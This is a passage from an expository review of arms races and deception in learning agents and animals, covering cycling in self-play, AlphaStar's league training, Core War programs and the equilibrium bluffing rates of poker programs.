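Baker and colleagues recognised that reward could not measure progress here. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked every box. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider. The researchers mention rating systems such as Elo as a better measure of improvement over earlier versions. But they report no matches between agents from different phases, a test that Nolfi and Floreano had applied to their robots two decades before.

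Hiders from the sixth phase would probably do well against seekers from the third, because they still build shelters and lock the ramps. Their strategy includes the earlier ones, unlike that of the predators that gave up chasing to lie in wait. It is harder to guess how later seekers would do against earlier hiders. After hundreds of millions of games in arenas where the ramps are locked at the edge, a seeker might no longer be good at carrying a ramp to a shelter. Finding out would require a match against hiders from the second phase.

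The researchers tested whether agents from later phases were more capable in general by training the network from each phase further on five new tasks. In one, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to where it had started. Performance rose with every phase, and the network from the sixth phase did 20 per cent better than the one from the first. In another, the agent watched boxes disappear behind walls and had to recall how many had gone to each side. The network from the first phase did best on this task, and later ones lost the ability. On tasks that required building with boxes, the phase made little difference, even though agents had learned to build in the second phase. Memory for places thus seems to have accumulated over the race, but skill in general did not.

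The hide-and-seek experiment also lacks a run in which one side stays fixed, which would show whether seekers learn to use ramps just as quickly against hiders that always build the same shelters. Nolfi and Floreano's experiment suggests that either result is possible, since fixed opponents were easy to beat in most of their arenas but nearly impossible to beat in the arena with lamps.

Baker and colleagues say the sequence ended because the game allows a limited set of strategies. They did not expect agents to go beyond the six phases unless someone extended the environment. Once the hiders have locked every movable object and closed their shelter, the seekers have no tools left to use. In Dawkins and Krebs's terms, the hiders have come close to an optimum that keeps the seekers from reaching theirs, though only when there are enough hiders and they have enough time.

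### Hiding without deceiving

The hide-and-seek game involves little deception. Hiders build shelters to block the seekers' view, and they take away ramps and lock boxes so that the seekers cannot use them. None of these tactics leads a seeker to act on false information. Baker and colleagues describe no decoy shelters, hiders that pretend to go one way and then go another, or seekers that pretend to leave.

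The rules help to explain this. Seekers earn their reward by seeing hiders, so hiders behind solid, locked walls are safe even if every seeker knows where they are. Those hiders gain nothing by misleading the seekers. Deception might help in a version of the game where hiders couldn't close their shelters, or where they had too few boxes and had to keep the seekers searching in the wrong place.

In one variant, the hiders had even less reason to deceive the seekers because they could disable them outright. The researchers replaced the usual reward with a contest over food, which seekers tried to collect and hiders tried to protect. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and build a wall around them, rather than building a large wall around the food as the researchers had expected.

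The robots' contests were not deceptive either. In the 1998 arena, prey that stayed still near a wall was not hiding, because its black marker remained visible against the white background. It was safe from a predator that lay in wait only because that predator did not approach, and one that did approach could see it. The experiments described so far therefore provide evidence about escalation and cycling in general, but almost no evidence about whether deceivers and detectors improve each other.

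### Wrestlers, and players who already know about ramps

Before the hide-and-seek work, Bansal and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a three-dimensional physics simulation to sumo wrestle and to shoot at a goal. Baker and colleagues name this among the work that encouraged them. Both sumo wrestlers have the same task, so their contest resembles one between rival males more than one between parasite and host. With no boxes to lock or ramps to remove, a wrestler has to improve by using its own body better, and an observer has no clear milestones for telling one phase from the next. Tests against older or unrelated opponents therefore matter even more in sumo than in hide-and-seek, where an observer can at least see a new use of a ramp.

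*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, describes games of hide-and-seek between two agents that already know a great deal, because each is controlled by a pretrained model of the kind that underlies chatbots. The agents see computer-generated images from their own position and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they review what went wrong and add notes to a "playbook" for later rounds. Hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. In 2019, agents had needed about 25 million games to reach the first of these steps and about 100 million to reach the second.

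As *AgentGarten* points out, these numbers do not measure how efficiently the two kinds of agent learn. A pretrained model starts with knowledge of what ramps are for, and its training data may include accounts of the 2019 experiment. It still had to learn how to carry out a plan to use a ramp through a camera and a few lines of code. In one game, for instance, a seeker's first leap from a ramp fell short, and it moved the ramp closer and tried again. The results add little to the evidence for an arms race, because they come from a single recorded run by the organisation that built the system, and the milestones stop at ramp use, with no sign yet of a counter-strategy from the hiders.

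When the robots of 1998 changed strategy, they lost the old one and had to evolve it again, but an agent with a playbook can keep notes on both chasing and lying in wait, and choose between them when it sees what its opponent is doing. This is close to the switching within a lifetime that Nolfi and Floreano expected cycling to favour. A playbook should make returning to old strategies much quicker. It would also make progress easy to test, since an experimenter could give one player the playbook from round 10 and the other the playbook from round 2.

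## Why do learned strategies cycle, and what stops the cycling?

Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey robots kept returning to strategies they had dropped, but did so less when they also faced past opponents. A game small enough to solve by hand explains both results.

### A hiding game with two places

A hider hides on the left or the right, and a seeker searches one side. The seeker wins a point if she finds the hider and loses a point if she doesn't. The hider's score is the reverse. Each player learns a single number between −1 and 1. The hider's number, *x*, sets her probability of hiding on the left, which is (1 + *x*)/2, so 1 means always left, −1 means always right, and 0 means an even chance. The seeker's number, *y*, sets her probability of searching the left in the same way. They pick the same side with probability (1 + *xy*)/2, so on average the seeker gains *xy* points per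 round and the hider loses the same amount.

The only Nash equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, because a player who leans either way gives the other something to exploit. Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, which means that each changes her number in proportion to how much the change would raise her own score. Adding to *x* costs the hider *y* per unit, and adding to *y* earns the seeker *x* per unit. With steps of size *s*, taken at the same moment, the new leanings are

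*x*′ = *x* − *sy* and *y*′ = *y* + *sx*.

If the hider starts out leaning left and the seeker has no leaning, the seeker begins to favour the left. The hider then drifts to the right. Once she has passed the middle, the seeker follows her, which makes the left safe again. On a graph of *x* against *y*, the pair circles the equilibrium. The squared distance from it after one step is

*x*′² + *y*′² = (*x* − *sy*)² + (*y* + *sx*)² = (1 + *s*²)(*x*² + *y*²),

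because the terms in *sxy* cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + *s*²). For *s* = 0.1 this is about 0.5 per cent a step, or 37 per cent over a full circle of 63 steps. Players who start at a distance of 0.1, where they are almost unpredictable, reach a distance of 1 after about 460 steps. By then one of them may be choosing the same place nearly every time. Each step was an improvement against the opponent's current leaning, but the opponent was moving too.

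Smaller steps slow the outward drift. In the limit of continuous time, the drift disappears and the players move in a perfect circle around the equilibrium, with *x* = *r* cos *t* and *y* = *r* sin *t*. The drift also disappears if the players take turns, so that the seeker responds to the hider's new leaning instead of the old one. They then keep circling on a slightly flattened loop.

Strategies also cycle in much larger games. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares a broad class of learning rules to a physical system that conserves energy, such as a frictionless pendulum. The conserved quantity corresponds to the players' total distance from the equilibrium. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the players can't drift away from it or settle into it, and they keep returning close to where they started.

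### Averaging over past play

In continuous time, the hider's leaning, *x*, falls at a rate equal to the seeker's leaning. The seeker's average leaning over a period *T* is therefore (*x*(0) − *x*(*T*))/*T*. Over a full cycle *x* returns to its starting value, so this average is zero, and the same holds for the hider. The players' average behaviour over a cycle is the equilibrium, even though they never play it at any moment.

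Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses this. Each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour so far, rather than to their latest behaviour. After *t* rounds, one more round can shift either player's average (*x̄* or *ȳ*) by at most 2/(*t* + 1), so the players overshoot less and less. In a continuous-time version of the hiding game, |*x̄*| + |*ȳ*| shrinks in inverse proportion to the time played. The averages settle, but the players' latest choices don't, because each player keeps switching between always left and always right, at longer and longer intervals.

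Poker programs commonly use a related method, regret minimisation. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round by always making the best single choice. If the seeker earned *u* per round on average, her regret is |*x̄*| − *u*, since always searching the hider's favourite place would have earned |*x̄*|. The hider earned −*u* and could have earned |*ȳ*|, so her regret is |*ȳ*| + *u*. The two regrets add up to |*x̄*| + |*ȳ*|, so if both go to zero, both averages go to the equilibrium. Some learning rules guarantee that a player's regret goes to zero against any opponent.

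Averaging is harder with neural networks, because averaging the connection strengths of two networks does not produce a mixture of their behavior. Designers therefore have to store old versions and choose among them at random, or train another network to imitate the whole history.

### Pulling strategies towards an anchor

Regularisation, in the sense that matters here, subtracts a penalty from each player's score that grows with her distance from some reference strategy. Let the hider's penalty be τ*x*²/2 and the seeker's τ*y*²/2, so that both pay for leaning either way. The steps become

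*x*′ = *x* − *s*(*y* + τ*x*) and *y*′ = *y* + *s*(*x* − τ*y*),

and each one multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − *s*τ)² + *s*²). With *s* = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the distance now shrinks by 0.5 per cent a step instead of growing by 0.5 per cent. The players spiral inwards, and their latest strategies settle as well as their averages.

This example is too easy because the reference strategy is already the equilibrium. In a real game the designer doesn't know the equilibrium, and a penalty that pulls the players towards some other strategy makes them settle away from it. With τ = 0.1, they settle about a tenth as far from the equilibrium as the reference strategy was. The designer can then use the strategy they settled on as the new reference and train again, which brings the players roughly ten times closer each time. The Stratego agent in the next section relies on a procedure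 like this.

Regularisation also has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied players who use a regulariser only to turn their accumulated past payoffs into a strategy. The regulariser keeps a player from jumping to whatever has had the highest payoff so far, but it does not change the game's payoffs. They proved that in zero-sum games such players return arbitrarily close to almost any starting point infinitely often, whichever regulariser each of them uses. Smoothing the response to past payoffs is evidently not enough to stop the cycling. The penalty in the hiding game works because it pulls the players back towards the reference strategy whenever they are away from it.

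### How to find cycles in a game

Whether learners can cycle depends on how the available strategies fare against one another. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(*v*, *w*), the score of agent *v* against agent *w*, and proves that any such function is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating *f* and the score is the difference *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), so an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all. In the cyclic part, every agent's scores average to zero over all possible opponents, so gains against some opponents are offset by losses against others.

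Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game, where each agent is a point on a disc and φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>. An agent beats every agent up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent up to half a turn clockwise. Self-play by gradient steps moves the agent clockwise and multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + *s*²), exactly as in the hiding game. Every new version beats the one before, but with *s* = 0.1, an agent that has gone round twice beats roughly its last 31 ancestors, loses to the 31 or so before those, and beats the ones before that. Cycling is expected to produce this pattern in a time-shift test.

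Balduzzi and colleagues compared whole populations, since individual progress means little in a cyclic game. Their measure, relative population performance, is the score one population gets against another when each picks its players with the probabilities that are hardest to exploit. They applied it to Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins over three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The best of four training methods trained each useful agent against the opponents it already beat, which made the population more varied. Self-play came last when the researchers judged it by its final agent. When they counted every agent it had produced, it did slightly better in Blotto than two of the other methods, which shows that self-play had found good strategies but lost them, as happened with the robots of 1998.

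They also point out that an agent that looks clearly inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen whole. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an observer who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that rock is worse, without knowing that rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper.

### Cycles are most common at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, looked for the skill levels at which cycles occur. They examined nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. For most games they built about 1,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying how far ahead each player searched and giving each its own random seed. They included some players that tried to lose, and recorded how every player did against every other.

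They then sorted the players into layers by computing the Nash equilibrium of the table of results, removing the players that the equilibrium uses, and repeating the calculation with the rest. The order of removal measures skill. The size of a layer measures how much its players beat one another in cycles. For example, rock, paper and scissors form a layer of three, while a single dominant player forms a layer of one.

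In all nine games the layers were small among the worst players, largest in the middle, and small again among the best, like a spinning top. There are many ways to play badly, and each beats some of the others. At the top, skill decides most games. This evidence is limited because the players came mostly from two search algorithms, and strong players of that kind may resemble one another more than strong players in general do. Games invented for research did not have this shape. In Blotto the layers kept growing with skill, because better players have to mix over more ways of placing the coins.

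That exception matters for deception because a bluffer, like a Blotto player, has to stay unpredictable however skilled she is. The narrow top that Czarnecki and colleagues found in Go and tic-tac-toe may therefore not exist in games where players hide things from each other, and cycles might persist there even among the best players. But Czarnecki and colleagues defined a strategy as a fixed choice of action in every situation, so a single agent that can randomise may still avoid these cycles.

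They also proved that long games contain enormous cycles. In the proof, two players use their opening moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play out the rest accordingly. Go allows enough of these signalling moves for a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the figure doesn't indicate how many cycles a learning agent will run into.

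In a small training experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but groups above a critical size, which differed between games, almost always reached the best strategy. A group of one was enough in a purely transitive game, while no group was large enough to stop the cycling in the disc game.

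### AlphaStar and its exploiters

DeepMind used a group of this kind to train AlphaStar, an agent for the computer game StarCraft II. In the game, two players build economies and armies on a map. Each player sees only what is near her own units, and many army types counter one another. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

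All agents began by imitating recorded human games. They then trained for 44 days in a "league" that also contained frozen copies of earlier agents, almost 900 in the end. The league had three types of learner:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, were the ones meant to become strong. They spent 35 per cent of their games on current main agents and 50 per cent on past players of all types. The remaining 15 per cent went to past exploiters and to older main agents that they could no longer beat.
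- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents alone, in order to find their weaknesses. After beating them in more than 70 per cent of games, or running out of time, an exploiter left a frozen copy in the league and started afresh from the imitation of human play.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The program chose harder past players more often. If an agent beat a given opponent with probability *p*, the program picked that opponent with a weight of (1 − *p*) raised to some power, so the agent never played opponents it always beat. Vinyals and colleagues argue that this suits a game full of cycles better than equal weights. With equal weights, a rare but deadly counter-strategy hardly affects an agent's average result over hundreds of opponents, so the agent could ignore it.

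They tested these choices in smaller experiments with one map, one race and main agents only. The ratings in the table are Elo scores, and under the model they used, a 400-point lead means winning about 84 per cent of games. The last column shows how often an agent beat the past version it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Win rate against the most troublesome past version |
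|---|---|---|
| The current agent (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents that forgot how to beat earlier opponents. Training equally against all past versions, as in fictitious play, prevented most of the forgetting but gave much weaker agents for the same amount of training, because they spent many games on opponents they had long outgrown. Fictitious play is guaranteed to reach equilibrium eventually in a two-player zero-sum game, but this can take a lot of training. Splitting training equally between the two methods produced strong agents that forgot little.

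Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised the relative population performance of the whole league from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent.

Even plain self-play cycled only weakly here. Its worst result against a past version was 46 per cent, whereas in a pure game of rock-paper-scissors it would be close to zero. One reason may be that training penalised agents whenever their choices departed from those of the network that imitated humans. Adding this penalty, a form of regularisation towards an anchor, raised the rating from 1,020 to 1,400. Vinyals and colleagues introduced it to keep agents exploring the full range of human strategies and did not test separately whether it reduced cycling.

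Vinyals and colleagues searched AlphaStar's full league for trios in which player A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3,000,000 of these trios included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted of main agents alone. The league trained three exploiters for every main agent, which explains part of this difference but hardly a factor of 15,000. Recent main agents consistently beat older ones. StarCraft therefore contains a great many cycles, and the main agents kept improving despite them because the exploiters forced them to deal with many strategies at once. The matches against humans don't show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

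### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past opponents directly. The agents are short programs called warriors, which compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter destructive instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

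A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the warriors and suggests changes to them. In each round, the algorithm evolves a new warrior against the champions of the previous *K* rounds and adds the winner to the line of champions, which stay fixed from then on. The researchers ran this process from 96 different human-written warriors and tested the champions on 317 other human-written warriors not used in training. They define a champion's generality as the share of these 317 warriors that it beat or tied.

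Warriors trained against a single fixed opponent became specialists. In a separate test against 294 human-written warriors, the evolved warriors collectively beat or tied with 96 per cent of the targets, but each one beat or tied with 28 per cent on average. Warriors trained over successive rounds against changing opponents became more general. Their behaviour also became more alike across separate runs, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

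The champions cycled too, in that some trios beat one another in a circle. Raising *K* from 1 to 10 reduced the number of these trios by 77 per cent. But generality, or performance against unfamiliar opponents, increased at every value of *K*, even when warriors faced only the latest champion (*K* = 1). Cycling and progress can evidently occur together if the game has both a transitive and a cyclic part, so finding one in nature doesn't rule out the other.

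Even the runs with *K* = 1 had some memory, though. Every round began with all earlier champions in the pool of warriors to modify, so a good design could return without being rediscovered. The algorithm was also designed to keep a variety of warriors within each round. The results therefore don't show what selection would do if it acted only on current winners against current opponents. They also don't show how much of the gain came from changing opponents, because the search against fixed opponents lasted only one round. The champions' behaviour changed more slowly over the rounds, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the total, which is also why fictitious play settles down.

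### What belongs to the game and what to the learning

A cycle in the table of results comes from the game and what its players are able to do. No learning rule can remove it, although better senses or more skill may take players to a part of the game with fewer cycles. The learning rule does determine whether players move around that cycle over time. In the hiding game, the payoffs leave no safe fixed choice. The players circle because each responds to the opponent's latest leaning, and they spiral outward because they do so in simultaneous steps of finite size. When they average over their past play, their mixture of choices settles, even though the payoffs are the same.

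The animal prediction, that old strategies return where strategies beat one another in a circle, holds only if selection responds mainly to current opponents. Natural selection probably meets this condition more often than AlphaStar's training did, because animals cannot be matched against extinct enemies. The rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved to be recurrent include the standard equation for selection among competing types, in which a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average.

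Both remedies also exist in weaker forms in nature. Where generations overlap, a young predator meets prey born at different times, which has the effect of averaging over a short period. Mutation works like the penalty. Suppose the hiders and seekers are two populations, each containing left-goers and right-goers, and a fraction μ of each type's offspring are the other type. Mutation then multiplies each population's leaning by 1 − 2μ every generation. With steps of 0.1, slightly more than one such offspring in 400 is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one. A small difference in mutation or migration could therefore make one population cycle forever while another with identical payoffs holds a steady mixture.

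A steady mixture in nature is therefore weak evidence against circular payoffs. Biologists would have to measure the payoffs separately by matching the types against one another. Long-term averages can also hide cycling, since records pooled over many generations of a cycling population could match the equilibrium proportions exactly and lead someone to conclude that the population was stable. The orderly ranking of AlphaStar's main agents is no evidence against the prediction either, because their designers intervened to produce it. Likewise, a program that averages over its past may settle on a fixed rate of bluffing, while a population under selection would only pass through that rate.

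## How often do poker and Stratego agents bluff, and why at that rate?

Poker theorists can calculate a fixed bluffing rate exactly if they reduce the game to one last bet. Two players have put chips into a pot of size *P*, and no more cards will be dealt. One player, the bettor, holds a hand that is either sure to win or sure to lose, and only she knows which. She can check (bet nothing) or bet an amount *B*. If she bets, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet and see who wins.

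The bettor should bet every winning hand, because she risks nothing. But if she bets only those, the caller will learn to fold every time, and the bets will earn nothing extra. She therefore needs to bet some losing hands as well.

### The rate for a single bet

Let β be the share of her bets that are bluffs. A caller who matches the bet wins *P* + *B* from a bluff and loses *B* to a real hand, so calling gains her β(*P* + *B*) − (1 − β)*B* on average. If this is positive, she should always call, and bluffing loses money. If it is negative, she should always fold, and the bettor should bluff with everything. Only zero is stable, which gives

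β = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

The same reasoning gives the caller's rate. A bluff gains *P* if the caller folds and loses *B* if she calls, while checking a losing hand gains nothing. If *k* is the probability of a call, bluffing and checking are equally good when (1 − *k*)*P* = *kB*, so *k* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets called |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the pot | 1 in 6 | 4 in 5 |
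| Half the pot | 1 in 4 | 2 in 3 |
| The pot | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Twice the pot | 2 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| Ten times the pot | 10 in 21 | 1 in 11 |

Searcy and Nowicki's condition for a signal to be honest on average leads to the same number. Their ceiling on the share of signals that are deceptive is *b*/(*b* + *c*). In poker, *b* is the *B* a caller saves by folding to a strong hand, and *c* is the *P* + *B* she gives up by folding to a bluff, so the ceiling is *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). At equilibrium the bettor bluffs as often as she can without giving callers a reason to ignore her bets. The ceiling is below one half because a caller always loses more by folding to a bluff than she saves by folding to a strong hand.

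Bluffing raises a bettor's winnings because it gets her good hands called, even though the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average. Suppose half of her hands are winners and she bets the size of the pot. If she never bluffs, a caller who knows this folds to every bet, and she averages half a pot per hand. If she also bets half of her losing hands, she averages three quarters of a pot.

How often each player bluffs or calls depends on the other player's payoffs. If an experimenter paid the bettor a bonus for every successful bluff, callers would have to call more often to keep bluffing unprofitable, but the share of bluffs would stay the same. To test whether agents adjust their rate of deception to the stakes, the experimenter would have to change what the receiver stands to gain or lose.

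### A complete game with three cards

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a miniature form of poker that researchers still use, most recently to train language models. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. If the first player bets, the second can call or fold. If the first player checks, the second can also check, and the higher card wins. The second player can instead bet one chip, and the first can then call or fold.

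Nobody gains by betting a queen, since a king will call and a jack will fold, so every bet comes from a king or a bluffing jack. With two chips in the pot and a bet of one, the formula gives a quarter as the share of bets that are bluffs and two thirds as the share of bluffs that are called. The second player's equilibrium strategy fits both numbers. After a check, she bets with every king and a third of her jacks. Facing a bet, she calls with every king and a third of her queens. An opponent who bluffs with a jack is equally likely to face a queen or a king, so the bluff is called two thirds of the time.

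The first player has many equilibrium strategies. She can bet the jack with any probability α between 0 and 1/3, provided she bets the king with probability 3α and calls with the queen with probability α + 1/3. Each of these strategies loses her an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. When α = 0, she never opens with a bet and so never bluffs. When α = 1/3, she opens with a bet on every king and a third of her jacks. Equilibrium fixes the share of bluffs among her bets but not how often she bluffs, so an observer who counted only bluffs per hand could judge one player honest and another deceptive when both play equally well.

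### Bluffing animals

Biologists explain persistent bluffing by frequency dependence, meaning that a bluffer gains less as bluffing becomes more common. In the one-bet game this happens only indirectly, because the average gain from a bluff, (1 − *k*)*P* − *kB*, does not depend on how many others bluff. It falls only once callers respond by calling more often. Because of this delay, separate populations of bettors and callers would circle the equilibrium, as the hider and seeker did.

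The check on bluffing is more direct in a game that the biologist Magnus Enquist devised in 1985. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. Each is weak or strong and knows only its own state. Each gives one of two signals, A or B, then flees, attacks, or waits to see whether the opponent leaves. Neither signal in itself reduces the animal's fitness. Honest strong animals show A, and honest weak ones show B. A weak animal that has shown B flees from A and fights another B. A cheat, which is a weak animal that shows A, frightens off honest weak animals and flees from any opponent that shows A, but a strong opponent attacks and injures it before it can get away.

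Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, lists the payoffs, and a rate of bluffing follows from them. Let *q* be the share of weak animals, *p* the share of these that cheat, *D* the cost of a fight between two weak animals, and *C* the injury a cheat suffers from a strong one. An honest weak animal earns *V*/2 − *D* on average against its own kind and nothing against anyone else. A cheat earns *V* against an honest weak animal, *V*/2 against another cheat, and −*C* against a strong one. The advantage of cheating over honesty is therefore

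*q*[*V*/2 + (1 − *p*)*D*] − (1 − *q*)*C*,

which falls as *p* rises. If half the animals are weak, *V* = 20, *D* = 8 and *C* = 14, cheating and honesty do equally well when half the weak animals cheat, and a third of all threats are then false. If *C* rises to 17, one weak animal in eight cheats and one threat in nine is false. From 18 upwards nobody cheats. Unlike in poker, the bluffer's own losses set the rate here, because the receivers never change their behaviour. Cheats limit one another by using up the supply of honest weak opponents.

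Biologists disagreed for years about whether such a mixture would evolve. Számadó proposed it in 2000, and he and Szalai found it in computer simulations in 2009. Hamblin and Hurd then found no signalling at all in theirs, and Helgesen and colleagues concluded that nobody had a working model of mixed bluffing. The two camps had made different assumptions about which strategies could evolve, which were present at the start, the payoffs, and the size of the costs. In 2017 Számadó varied these assumptions, running 3,000 combinations of costs from the 2009 study ten times each, as well as the 12 combinations his critics had used.

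The starting population and the range of costs mattered most. When a population began with a random mixture of all 36 possible strategies, signalling, honest or not, usually failed to evolve. Other populations began with only eight strategies, including honest signallers, cheats, and animals that ignored signals and always attacked or always fled. Honest populations and mixtures of honest animals and cheats were then both common, even though all 36 strategies could still appear by mutation. Signalling hardly ever evolved under his critics' costs, whatever else he changed.

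Changing the payoffs had a smaller effect. Számadó and Szalai had subtracted the penalty for fighting from the payoffs of two equally strong animals even when both fled. Helgesen and colleagues removed this penalty when both fled, which seems more natural. The penalty had made meetings between cheats worse for them and so strengthened the check on cheating. Without it, cheating evolved less often, but this change alone never eliminated cheating.

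Számadó defends the narrow start by arguing that signals develop from movements that already carry information, such as the opening steps of a fight. This fits Krebs and Dawkins's example of a dog that bares its teeth before biting. The model therefore explains how bluffing persists once animals respond to threats, but not how they came to respond. Deception does not last where honest signals never become established. Scott, Kiers and West (2025) modelled plants that could warn their neighbours of an attack in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*. A false warning makes competing neighbours waste resources on defence, so lying can spread for a while. But in their basic model, natural selection never favours true warnings, and the neighbours evolve to ignore the signal.

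### Is deception rare?

Scott and colleagues add that dishonest signals can be stable at a low frequency, such as those of the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that occasionally gives false alarm calls and steals the food that fleeing meerkats leave behind. The theory requires only that receivers still gain by responding, though biologists often describe the condition as a low frequency of dishonesty. Nearly half of all final bets in poker can therefore be bluffs, and the share of false alarms can be far higher where ignoring a real one can be fatal.

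Even the limit of one half holds only for the last bet. Suppose there are three rounds of pot-sized bets and the cards don't change. On the last round, two thirds of the bets come from winning hands. On the round before, a caller who then faces another bet can do no better on average than fold and lose the amount of the call. The earlier calculation therefore applies again, with "will bet again" in place of "has a winning hand", so the bettor should bet again after two thirds of her bets. The same is true one round earlier. Winning hands therefore make up (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, of the opening bets. The other 19 in 27, about 70 per cent, are bluffs, most of which the bettor later gives up.

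Some animals bluff at roughly similar rates. Male fiddler crabs threaten rivals with one oversized claw, and a male that loses his grows a replacement that is about as long but lighter and weaker. Backwell, Christy and colleagues reported in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (2000) that up to 44 per cent of the males in a population had such claws. But this figure is a poor test of the theory, because it depends on how many crabs lose a claw as well as on how much a crab gains by bluffing.

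Footballers choose when to deceive. David, Condon and colleagues (2011), in *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, watched 60 televised matches from six professional leagues and classified 169 of 2,803 falls, or 6 per cent, as dives. A player who dives imitates the effect of a tackle to win a free kick. Players dived about twice as often near the opponents' goal, where a free kick is most valuable, as in their own half. They also dived more often when the score was level. Referees rewarded a third of the dives and punished none.

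The biologists had also expected dives to succeed less often where they were more common. Instead, in all six leagues, the more often players dived, the larger the share of dives that referees rewarded. This is evidence against frequency dependence only if frequent diving influences referees' decisions. Players may instead dive more in leagues where referees are easier to fool. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to change the referees' behaviour and watch how the players respond, which is much easier with trained agents than with professional footballers.

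### How poker programs learned to bluff

Most strong poker programs use a form of regret minimisation that treats each decision point separately. A decision point is defined by the player's own cards and all the betting so far. For each possible action, the program keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual mixture of actions. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, plays again and updates the totals. Its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, for the reason given earlier.

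Bluffing emerges from this bookkeeping, although nothing in the program marks a bet with a jack as deceptive. If a program playing Kuhn's game against itself folds the queen too readily, betting the jack earns more than checking it, so the total for that bet rises and the program makes it more often. Folding the queen then loses money, so the total for calling rises and the program calls more often, which makes bluffing less profitable again.

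Texas hold'em, the form of poker most professionals play, has far too many decision points to store a strategy for each one when players can bet any amount. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which plays the two-player game, instead works out its strategy afresh at every turn. It looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that. The researchers trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations, without any human games. Before choosing an action, DeepStack calculates how it would act with every hand it could plausibly hold, then looks up the action for the cards it has. This lets it balance bluffs against strong hands, because the share of bluffs depends on all the hands it would bet.

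Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the same game that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes. During play, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand. Their later program, Pluribus, played five opponents at once. It also started from a strategy learned by playing copies of itself, and searched a few moves ahead. The search allowed for the possibility that opponents might switch among several ways of playing the rest of the hand.

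All three programs beat professionals. The last column gives their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Program and match | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | About 45,000 | 49 |
| Libratus, January 2017 | Four leading specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 15 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 5 |

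The rows can't be used to rank the programs, because the opponents differed in strength and Pluribus played a different form of the game. In the DeepStack match, only 11 of the 33 professionals completed the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for. DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

The reports on these matches give winnings but not the share of bets that were bluffs. We can only infer that the programs bluffed at about the theoretical rate from how close they were to equilibrium, and the evidence for this is stronger in some games than in others. For two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy that loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand even to a perfect opponent. For the game that DeepStack and Libratus played, nobody can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. DeepStack's designers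 instead tested it against a program that searches for profitable replies. This program had beaten earlier poker programs heavily, but it lost to DeepStack.

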